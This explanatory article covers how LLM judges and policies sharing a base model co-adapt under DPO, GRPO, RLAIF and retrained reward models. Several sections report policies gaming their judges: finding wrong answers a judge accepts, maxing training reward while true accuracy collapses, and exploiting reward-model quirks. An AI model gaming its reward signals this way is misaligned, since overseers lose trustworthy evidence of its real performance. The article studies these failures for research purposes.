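# Co-adaptation of a judge and a policy trained from the same base model

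## Judge, policy and base model: how they are related and what independence means

Co-adaptation of a judge and a policy can occur when developers train one large language model on the verdicts of another. The policy is the model being trained. It writes responses, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to write more responses like those that scored well. This cycle repeats over many rounds. If the judge also changes, either because developers retrain it on the policy's responses or because a single model does both jobs, then the outputs of each shape the other, and the two co-adapt. In many such systems the judge and the policy started as the same base model, which raises the practical question of whether the judge will keep catching the policy's mistakes or come to approve them.

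### From a base model to a judge

A base model is a network that has been pretrained but not trained further. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it better at predicting the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text. The network acquires general linguistic patterns, factual knowledge and reasoning ability at this stage, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. A textbook with the same title (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.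 Developers turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller and more select body of data.

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response.

The two main kinds of judge are reward models and prompted judges. Developers train a reward model specifically to output a score. As Liu and colleagues describe it, they usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with one that produces a single number. They then train the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair labelled, so that it scores the better response higher. A prompted judge is an ordinary language model that receives written instructions, the user's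 question and one or two responses, and writes a verdict.

Humans supplied the labels in the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). AI models now also supply them, largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a capable model costs less than a cent. AI judges also made it possible to train on tasks with no checkable answer, by scoring each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt.

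Some pipelines still send the hard cases to people and the rest to a model, and Lambert reports that companies still treat human data as a major advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have less noise and more bias. For co-adaptation, this difference matters more than the price of the labels, because noise tends to cancel over many labels, but bias is consistent, so training will push the policy toward it.

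### Two update rules

Two rules for turning verdicts into changes of weights recur throughout this research. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, learns from pairs. For each prompt, the judge marks one response as chosen, $y_w$, and another as rejected, $y_l$. Training then minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

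$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y$ for that prompt, and $p_0(y)$ is the same quantity for the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. The growth $g(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio $p(y)/p_0(y)$, so it measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how tightly the rule ties the policy to the reference. Training pushes the growth to be larger for the chosen response than for the rejected one. At the start the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen response's probability then doubles and the rejected one's halves, the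 loss falls to about 0.63 with $\beta$ at 0.1.

DPO needs no separate reward model because the log-ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference's already acts as one. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a policy that optimally balances high reward against closeness to the reference determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. They also showed that the pairs that change the policy's weights most are those its implicit reward ranks opposite to the label. A pair the judge mislabels therefore changes the weights most when the policy had ranked it correctly.

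Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works from scores. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, the judge gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each response receives an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

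That is the response's score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the judge accepts one response out of four, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, the standard deviation about 0.43, and the advantages are about +1.73 for the accepted response and −0.58 for each of the others. If the judge gives all four the same score, none stands above the average and the question teaches the policy nothing. The update then gives each token (a word or piece of a word) of each response the value

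$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \bar{\rho}_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

and maximises the average of these values, taken first over the tokens of each response and then over the group. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of the $t$-th token of response $i$ under the updated policy, divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The clipped ratio $\bar{\rho}_{i,t}$ is the same number kept between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Tokens in responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens in the others less so. The clipping removes any incentive to move a token's probability far in one update. The last term, a measure of the distance between the policy and a reference policy, penalises drift.

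GRPO needs verdicts faster than any team of human raters could supply them. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions with 64 responses to each, so one pass over the questions requires scoring about 9.2 million responses.

The judge's verdict is the only information about quality in either rule, so a wrong verdict changes the weights just as a right one would.

### What the models share, and when the judge changes

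A judge and a policy can be related more or less closely. In the loosest relationship considered here, they share a base model but are fine-tuned separately. In *DeepSeekMath*, the first reward model started from DeepSeekMath-Base 7B, while the policy started from DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, a fine-tuned version of that base. Sharing a base is common, and Rafailov and colleagues note that a reward model often starts from the same fine-tuned model as the policy. A closer relationship is for the judge to be a snapshot, a saved copy of the policy that judges while the original continues training. The two are identical when the copy is made and diverge afterwards. In the closest relationship, judge and policy share the same current weights, so a single network is prompted either to answer or to grade.

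Judges also differ in when they change. A frozen judge stays fixed while the policy trains, as in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method of training on AI feedback guided by written principles. A live judge changes during the policy's training, either at intervals or at every step. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that periodically retrains the reward model on fresh samples from the policy, because an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. In self-rewarding training, the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a model grades its own responses, DPO on those grades produces the next model, and that model grades the next batch, so the judge changes once a round. If the network being trained grades its own responses throughout training, every update to the policy also updates the judge.

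How much a judge shares with the policy and when the judge is updated are separate choices, with one exception. A judge that shares only a base model with the policy can still be updated every round, and a judge that starts as an exact copy of the policy can stay frozen throughout training. The exception is a judge that always uses the policy's current weights, which cannot stay frozen while the policy trains. Because the two choices are otherwise separate, an experimenter can find the cause of a failure by freezing the judge without changing what it initially shares with the policy, or by substituting an unrelated judge on the same update schedule.

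### Independence, defined through errors

Evaluator independence is the degree to which the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the policy's mistakes. If the judge is fully independent, the policy making a particular error is no evidence that the judge will miss it.

Suppose a policy answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, and a judge accepts every right answer. If the judge also accepts 20% of wrong answers, regardless of the mistake, it accepts 6 of the 30. But if 15 of the 30 come from one misconception that the judge shares, it accepts all 15 of those and 20% of the other 15, for a total of 18 wrong answers.

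The false approval rate, the share of wrong responses that the judge accepts, has risen from 20% to 60%. The policy looks better to anyone who sees only the verdicts, because the judge accepts 88 of the same 100 answers instead of 76. Exposing the difference requires a held-out check, a measure of true quality that neither model sees or trains on, such as a secret answer key. The judge–truth gap is the judge's acceptance rate minus the true accuracy measured by this check. It is 6 percentage points for the independent judge and 18 for the one with the shared misconception.

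The gap doesn't show errors that cancel out. A judge that accepts 18 wrong answers and rejects 18 right ones has a gap of zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that real judges make both kinds of mistake. It scored models by how often their answers to multiple-choice questions matched a judge model's own answers. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer when it gives the same one itself, and rejects any right answer to a question it gets wrong. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understate that of stronger ones.

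A high false approval rate does not prove dependence either. A lenient judge that accepted 60% of wrong answers at random would also pass 18 of the 30 on average. But the two kinds of judge affect training differently. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to one question under GRPO, four of them right and four with the misconception. Under the lenient judge, the right answers always score 1 and the wrong ones average 0.6, so over many such groups training favors the right answers. A judge that shares the misconception and accepts all eight gives every response an advantage of zero, so training does not correct the error. If that judge also rejects the right answer, the four wrong responses get an advantage of +1 and the four right ones −1, and training makes the policy more likely to repeat the mistake.

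The example in which half of the errors coincide is not far-fetched. On one leaderboard of 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a larger leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not translate directly into 15 out of 30.

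Judges can be accurate without being independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where zero means no relation, compared with 0.20 for a group of smaller and much less accurate open models. Some of this correlation could come from questions that are hard for every judge, but when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the open models, the correlation among the frontier judges barely changed on one dataset and fell slightly on another. An unrelated judge is therefore not automatically independent, and any harm from a shared base model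 has to be measured in addition to this general overlap.

Independence can fail in three ways. First, the judge and policy may share errors from the start, as in the example. The judge may also show self-preference, a tendency to rate its own outputs or those of related models above equally good ones from elsewhere. Second, the policy may learn which errors the judge accepts. The independent judge in the example accepted 6 of the 30 wrong answers. If training replaces the other 24 with mistakes of the kind it accepted, all 30 will pass even though the judge has not changed. Liu and colleagues make the same point in statistical terms, showing that a reward model can be accurate on average over its own data and still fail on the responses that optimisation favours. Third, the judge may change, so that it accepts in a later round what it would have rejected in an earlier one. Co-adaptation in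 the full sense needs a live judge, because the policy's learning and the judge's drift can reinforce each other only while the judge is changing.

A related idea in political economy is cultural capture, in which regulators come to share the outlook of the people they regulate because they see them as members of their own group, look up to them or move in the same circles. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) used it to help explain why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks before 2008, arguing that bribes and job offers were not the whole answer. He observes that regulators and the industry's representatives are often "really the same people, only at different points in their careers". A shared base model resembles this common background, which gives both sides the same assumptions before any particular case comes up. The rest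 of the account does not fit a frozen judge, which has no career prospects or social ties and can pass a shared error without any sign of who wrote it. Kwak also concedes that cultural capture is usually impossible to prove, since nobody can rerun a regulatory decision with a different regulator. With language models, researchers can run that experiment by replacing the judge, keeping everything else the same and counting the errors that get through.

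## AI feedback from a frozen judge built on the same base model

The policy writes two or more responses to each prompt, and the frozen judge assesses them against general principles or a rubric. Developers can feed the verdicts straight into an update rule such as GRPO, but then the judge has to run throughout training. Alternatively, they can collect a large batch of verdicts at the start, train a reward model to predict them, and use the reward model to score the policy's responses from then on. The judge then labels each pair only once, but the reward model can add its own errors to those it copies from the judge.

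### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) trained a reward model before reinforcement learning. It aimed to make an assistant harmless without human labels marking which outputs were harmful. Anthropic started with an assistant it had trained on human feedback for helpfulness alone. Given a prompt designed to draw out harmful advice, this assistant answered, criticised its answer under one of 16 written principles, and rewrote it. It made four rewrites for each of about 183,000 prompts. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and on helpful answers to ordinary prompts to produce the starting policy.

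The researchers introduced the judge, a "feedback model", in the second stage. The starting policy wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and the judge received them as options A and B of a multiple-choice question, with a randomly drawn principle as the criterion. The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each option, so a close comparison got a label like 0.6 to 0.4 rather than 1 to 0. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, mixed with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, and then trained the policy against it.

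In the main version, the feedback model was a pretrained language model with no further training. In a variant where the judge reasoned step by step before answering, the helpful assistant served as the judge. Bai and colleagues call the feedback model "an independent model", meaning one separate from the policy. Both came from the same series of pretrained models, so the feedback model's mistakes were not independent of the policy's. For the reward model, they refer to the procedure in their earlier work.

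Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human harmlessness labels, at the same level of helpfulness. With too much training, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. The step-by-step judge also led the policy to give more extreme responses, because its reasoning usually committed it to one option and pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues got better behaviour by clamping those probabilities between 40% and 60%, which preserved which option the judge preferred but removed most of its confidence.

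Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested how much the judge's size matters in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Their policies and reward models all started from PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of the Google models they used. With the much larger PaLM 2 L as judge, human raters preferred the trained policy's summaries to those of the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. With PaLM 2 XS as judge, the figure was 68%, which was not significantly lower than 71%.

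PaLM 2 XS agreed with human preferences on only 62.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, while PaLM 2 L agreed on 78.0%. A judge that is right 63% of the time can still improve the policy, as long as its errors are mostly noise and not bias, because it pushes the policy in the right direction more often than in the wrong one. Small judges were biased toward a response because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues removed much of this bias by having the judge compare every pair in both orders and averaging the results. This works because swapping the order reverses the position bias, but no similar swap reverses the bias caused by a false belief.

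In the same-size experiment, judge and policy shared a base but had different fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues went further with direct RLAIF, which has no reward model. The judge rates each response from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability $P(i)$ that the judge gives to each:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$$

In direct RLAIF, a judge that gives equal probability to scores of 7 and 8 produces a score of 7.5, which the method rescales to between −1 and 1. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights. Raters preferred the trained policy to the starting policy 66% of the time. On summaries, direct RLAIF beat the version with a reward model in 60% of comparisons.

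### Why an equal judge can teach

A frozen judge built on the same base model as the policy has no knowledge that the policy lacked at the start of training. Training can still help if judging an answer is easier than producing one, a difference that researchers call the generation–verification gap. In the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 takes some search, but checking that 7 × 3 − 2 equals 19 takes only a moment.

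Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, give the gap an exact definition. Let $Q(y)$ be the true quality of response $y$, between 0 and 1. The policy writes two responses to the same prompt, $y$ and $y'$, and the judge picks one. The gap is the expected quality of the pick minus the expected quality of a single response, and it splits into two factors:

$$\text{Gap} = \mu\,\nu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}\,|Q(y)-Q(y')|, \qquad \nu = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\,|Q(y)-Q(y')|\,(q-\tfrac{1}{2})\big]}{\mu}$$

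Here $q$ is the probability that the judge prefers the better response. The factor $\mu$ measures how much the policy's responses differ in quality, and $\nu$ measures how much better the judge does than a coin toss, with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality. If two responses typically differ by 0.2 and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. The formula does not include the policy's ability to write a better response on demand.

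Motwani and colleagues then prove that training can use this gap to improve responses. They consider an idealised update that multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta R}$ and rescales, where $R$ is the response's chance of beating another response from the current policy and $\beta$ is the size of the step. For a small step, average quality changes by about $\beta$ times the covariance between quality and reward. That covariance equals half the gap, so quality rises by about $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\text{Gap}$. The proof covers one small step, and the next step helps only if the gap is also positive for the updated policy.

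They also measured the gap directly. Alibaba's Qwen3 models wrote several stories for each prompt, then chose the best by comparing every pair. GPT-5.2, the outside judge, preferred the chosen stories to single attempts, even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

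A policy can improve even when its judge is worse at the task. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, using problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition. Their policy scored 50% before training and GPT-4o scored 42%, but the policy reached 67% after training with GPT-4o as judge. That policy and GPT-4o do not share a base model. In the same work, also known as RLSR (reinforcement learning from self-reward), a frozen copy of Qwen 2.5 7B judged a policy that started from the same model. On Countdown, this policy improved by about 20%, as much as one trained with a program that checked the answers exactly.

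That success depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. Simonds and colleagues tried four versions. With three of them, the policy found wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its true performance worsened. $\nu$ had turned negative, meaning that the judge favoured worse responses on balance. The gap can also disappear without any exploitation. $\mu$ falls to zero if the policy's responses all become equally good or equally bad, and $\nu$ falls to zero if they still differ in quality but the judge can no longer distinguish better from worse.

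The gap is also likely to be small when checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. A model can check a sum it didn't work out itself, but if it has learned the wrong date for a treaty, it will accept that date from a copy of itself. A good score on puzzles is therefore weak evidence that a judge built on the policy's base model is reliable on facts.

### Rubric Curriculum RL

Motwani and colleagues used the policy's own starting snapshot as the judge for creative writing, which has no answer key or exact checker. They trained the policy, an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small set of additional ones. The judge is therefore the policy without the added weights.

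For each prompt the policy writes $G = 8$ stories, and the judge compares every pair on one criterion at a time. The reward of story $i$ on criterion $m$ is its win rate against the others:

$$R^{(m)}_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} w^{(m)}_{ij}$$

where $w^{(m)}_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge prefers story $i$ to story $j$ on that criterion and 0 otherwise. Training starts with a single criterion, whether the story does what the prompt asked, and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion always carries half of the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.

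At step 250, three criteria are active. Suppose a story beats five of its seven rivals on character depth (the newest criterion), four on plot coherence and two on following the prompt. Its reward is ½ × 5/7 + ¼ × 4/7 + ¼ × 2/7, or about 0.57. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the group average is always 0.5. The method uses a variant of GRPO that subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation, so this story's advantage is about +0.07.

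Win rates avoid the problem of a judge giving every response full marks, which leaves the policy with no training signal. But eight dreadful stories have the same average win rate as eight excellent ones, 0.5, so only a held-out check, not the training reward, can show whether the policy is improving.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories from the trained and the original model, and they preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares the stories, the trained model won 73.9% of comparisons against the original, while a model trained on absolute scores from a fixed rubric won 57.5%. Hossain and colleagues found that judges from different companies share many errors, so the human result is the stronger evidence. The automatic results were also less consistent. On another writing benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the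 trained model's stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score than the original's, 40.0 against 40.8.

The changing criteria account for less of the improvement in fiction than the method's name suggests. The FictionBench win rate was 69.6% with pairwise comparisons and the whole rubric active from the start, but only 55.7% with the curriculum and absolute scores. Three random orderings of the criteria did at least as well as the planned one. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the curriculum mattered more than the pairwise comparisons. The full method raised the score by 14.6%, and the curriculum with absolute scores raised it by 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easy enough to check that comparing answers adds little.

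The benefit also grew with model size. When each model was judged by its own snapshot, the win rate over the original rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. This fits the finding that larger models have a wider generation–verification gap, and suggests that very small models have little to gain from judging themselves.

### What developers disclose about their judges

DeepSeek has described using its own model as a judge in two reports. According to one of them, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 gave "self-feedback on open-ended questions" during its own alignment training, with several votes on each verdict, so the judge and policy were versions of the same model. The description of this self-feedback does not specify which checkpoint voted or whether its weights stayed frozen.

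The report gives the judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses. DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0, and 89.6 when it took the majority of six votes. Voting cannot correct an error that the model makes consistently, because all six votes will repeat it.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explicitly describes a judge that is not frozen. For hard-to-verify tasks, DeepSeek dropped the separate reward model. The network being trained also scores responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its responses and its scoring together. The paper calls the resulting scores "highly robust" but gives no false approval rate to support this.

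Reports of academic experiments tend to give more detail. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy starts from Qwen3-4B-Base, and one of the judges is Qwen3-8B, which answers yes or no to each criterion of a rubric. The two models belong to the same family, but they differ in size, so they cannot be copies of one base model. In another version, a simple classifier turns a judge model's output into a probability that the response meets the criterion, and both the classifier and the judge stay frozen while the policy trains. The experimenters changed only the judge, keeping the policy, data and training settings the same, and used GPT-4o to evaluate the final models.

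### What freezing secures and what it leaves open

A frozen judge gives a response the same verdict at step 1,000 as at step 1, apart from random variation in its output. If its acceptance rate rises, the policy or the prompts must have changed. The policy's outputs also cannot influence the judge, which rules out co-adaptation in the full sense. This also holds for Rubric Curriculum RL, even though its criteria change, because the researchers fix the schedule for those changes in advance.

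A judge with fixed weights keeps the errors it started with, and when it shares a base with the policy, some of those are likely to be the policy's errors too. Before training, developers can measure the judge's accuracy only on responses that already exist. Bai and colleagues had the starting policy write the pairs for their reward model so that the two would be well matched, and expected this to hold "at least during early phases" of training. Lee and colleagues use the term staleness for what happens later, as the policy's responses become less like the ones the reward model learned from. A prompted judge avoids this problem because it never trained on the early responses, but nobody has tested it on the later ones either.

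Motwani and colleagues observed the effect when they trained models on one criterion at a time. The stories kept improving on the chosen criterion for all 200 steps, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Their curriculum therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps. Simonds and colleagues also found that their frozen judge accepted a slowly growing share of wrong answers on simple integration problems, although the policy still improved overall.

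A frozen judge may also limit how much the policy can improve. When Qwen 2.5 7B wrote its own practice problems and a frozen copy graded its solutions, its score on the Integration Bee rose by 8% to 43% and then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues think it probably levelled off because the judge stayed at the level of the original model. They did not repeat the run with an updated judge, and the exam has only 20 problems, so this explanation remains a guess. Retraining the reward model periodically would keep it from going stale, but Lee and colleagues consider this time-consuming, and the policy would no longer be graded against a fixed standard.

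## Reward models retrained alongside the policy

Developers retrain reward models because they become less accurate as the policy's responses move away from those the reward model learned from. This is called distribution shift, and training tends to push the policy toward responses the reward model overrates.

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, measured this movement in a video generator, where it happens fast. They trained the generator against a frozen reward model and compared the scores of generated and real clips. At the start, generated clips averaged 0.67 and real ones 0.55. After 1,000 updates, generated clips averaged 0.78 and real ones 0.54. Even as their scores rose, a separate measure of how much motion the generated clips contained fell from 68 to 28, and image quality dropped too.

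The direct remedy is to have people label responses from the current policy and retrain the reward model on those labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examined this in AlpacaFarm, a testbed that simulates human feedback. Overoptimisation, in which the policy gains reward by exploiting quirks of the reward model, tended to decrease over the rounds as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but the improvements shrank with each round. Restarting the policy from its base model every round was robust but limited how far training could go. Other ways of starting a round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, so improving the reward model does not necessarily fix a policy that has already exploited it.

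Fresh human labels for every round are expensive, and most recent methods get their labels from other sources. The source of the labels matters at least as much as how often the reward model is updated, because a reward model retrained on wrong labels will learn to reward the policy's errors.

### Cooper: labels from an answer checker

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, retrained a reward model for mathematics at every training step. Its input is a question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and its output is a score between 0 and 1. The labels for retraining come from Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the reference. Each step goes as follows:

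1. The policy writes 16 responses to each question. The reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. For each question, the algorithm picks at random one response that Math-Verify accepts. This is the positive example.
3. A helper model rewrites that response so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify doesn't reject the result, the helper tries again. This is the negative example.
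4. The reward model trains on the pairs. Questions that produced no valid pair are skipped.

The last update minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(y_{\text{pos}}) - R(y_{\text{neg}})\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score before the conversion to a 0–1 scale. The loss falls as the right response's score rises above the wrong one's.

Math-Verify's rejections are unreliable, so using the policy's own rejected responses as negatives, though simpler, would have trained the reward model to give lower scores to correct answers. In a test on 1,098 responses, 96% of those Math-Verify accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones because it often failed to parse answers in unusual formats.

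Hong and colleagues tried two starting policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, each time using the same model as the helper. They initialized the reward model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a math model from the same family as the first policy. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 58,700 solutions from 11 language models, keeping only those on which Math-Verify and another Qwen model agreed.

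The Qwen policy collapsed when the reward model was frozen. Around step 120, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 58% to below 52%, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1, the maximum. It finished at 29.7%. (The paper gives this run an average of 38.9% over five tests, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%.) With retraining, the reward stayed around 0.5 and the policy finished at 58.05%. The two runs differed in whether the reward model changed, so this is good evidence that retraining prevented the collapse. The Llama policy also got much worse under the frozen reward model, which came from a different model family, so this kind of failure does not require a shared base model.

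A policy rewarded directly by Math-Verify, with no reward model, reached 57.55%. Cooper scored only about half a point higher, both on MATH500 and on the average of the five tests. Most of the benefit of retraining therefore came from removing a weakness in the reward model that Math-Verify does not have.

It is less clear how retraining closed the loopholes. Each training pair consists of a correct response and a corrupted copy of it, so neither is a response that fooled the reward model. Hong and colleagues think the reward model's decision boundaries adapt as the policy changes. A direct test would be to give the retrained model the responses that had fooled the frozen one. The retrained model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed near 89.7% throughout, but that benchmark does not contain those responses.

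### Mutual-Taught: labels from the policy's own progress

Many tasks have no answer key, so Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, got their labels by assuming that the policy improves. Their method follows expectation–maximization, a statistical procedure that estimates a hidden quantity using the current model, refits the model to the estimate, and repeats. Here the hidden quantity is the distribution of responses that people would prefer.

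In the first half of each cycle, the E-step, the policy writes five responses to each prompt, the current reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. In the second half, the M-step, the policy stays fixed. For each prompt, the researchers take one response from the policy before the update, $y_{t-1}$, and one from after it, $y_t$. They label the newer one as better and fit the next reward model to those labels:

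$$r_t = \arg\max_r\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(y_t) - r(y_{t-1})\big)\big]$$

Nobody checks whether the newer response is better, but it is expected to be because DPO trained the policy toward responses that the old reward model, $r_{t-1}$, scored highly.

A filter removes some doubtful pairs, but it also relies on the old reward model. It drops a pair if that model scores the newer response lower than the older one by at least a threshold, which is the standard deviation of the model's scores for the older policy's responses. Suppose the threshold is 1, and the policy has learned to add impressive but false citations. If the old reward model gives the newer response 3 and the older one 1, the filter keeps the pair, and retraining strengthens the preference for false citations. If the scores are reversed, the filter drops the pair. If the old model prefers the older response by less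 than 1, the filter keeps the pair, which is still labelled in favour of the newer response. Because every remaining label favours the newer response, these comparisons can't teach the reward model that the policy has become worse.

Shi and colleagues limit the damage in two other ways. They start each retraining from the original reward model and mix in pairs it labelled, which keep the new model's preferences close to the original's. They also keep only the policy checkpoint that most often beats the previous policy, and stop if it wins less than 60% of the time. However, the old reward model decides those wins, so this safeguard fails if the policy has learned to exploit that model.

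Even so, the method worked over the short runs tested. Both models were built on Llama 3. On AlpacaEval-2, which uses GPT-4 to judge chat responses, the policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, despite using more prompts to train the policy.

The reward model's score on RewardBench, whose labels come from outside the training loop, rose from 84.7 to 87.0. Almost all of the gain came from reasoning, where its score rose from 86.4 to 95.7, while its chat and safety scores ended at or slightly below their starting points. Shi and colleagues suggest that the policy was already stronger at reasoning, so its newer responses there made better training data. Mistral-7B, an unrelated policy, reached 46.8% on AlpacaEval-2 when trained with the retrained reward model, compared with 42.0% with the original. This is some evidence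 that the reward model had not merely learned the style of the policy it was retrained alongside. But the experiments covered only two rounds, and Shi and colleagues caution that overoptimisation may occur if the cycle continues without limit.

### Critics and rubrics that follow the policy

Several methods from 2026 retrain a critic, a model that writes advice on how to improve a response. Like reward models, critics become outdated as the policy changes. The policy may no longer need advice that helped it earlier, and it may become able to use advice that was once too hard to follow.

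In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), the critic and the policy both start from Qwen3-8B. The critic writes four critiques of the same response, and the policy revises the response under each. A frozen outside model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, scores each critique from 1 to 10 on whether it identified a real weakness, whether the policy followed it and whether that aspect of the response improved. GRPO trains the critic on those scores. The policy then learns through DPO to prefer successful revisions to its first attempts.

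The critic that advises the policy changes every round, but the judge that rewards the critic does not. After three rounds, the policy's score on WritingBench, a test of writing, had risen from 72.33 to 76.72. A policy trained with the same amount of data, but with a critic trained only against the starting policy, reached 75.96. The difference is small, but when three students compared the two policies' responses to 50 prompts, the majority preferred the co-evolved policy on 36 and the other on 5. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues also checked the judge against Claude Opus 4.8, which picked the same best critique for 89.5% of prompts. Hossain and colleagues showed that such agreement can include shared mistakes.

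*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains the critic and an agent together, and rewards the critic according to how much the agent's performance improves after the advice. This ties the critic's reward to task results, but a policy can also improve without good advice. In one experiment by Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, revising with the right critique raised the writing score by 2.78 points, but revising with no critique still raised it by 0.97. A reward based only on improvement would also credit the critic for gains the policy would have made without a critique.

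*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) uses two stages to train a critic for models that write web pages. In the first stage, the critic reads the requirements and the source code, without running the page, and predicts which requirements the page meets. Browser tests supply the true labels. The second stage starts only once these predictions are reliable, and the critic's reward then also depends on whether its advice improved the page.

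A judge's standards can change even when its weights do not. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) kept every model's weights fixed and revised the agent's harness (the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory) together with the rubric for judging the agent. After each round, the system proposes new criteria based on the agent's recent failures. A judge marks which criteria each run violated, without seeing whether the run succeeded. Criteria that separate failed runs from successful ones gain priority, and those whose failures no longer occur become dormant.

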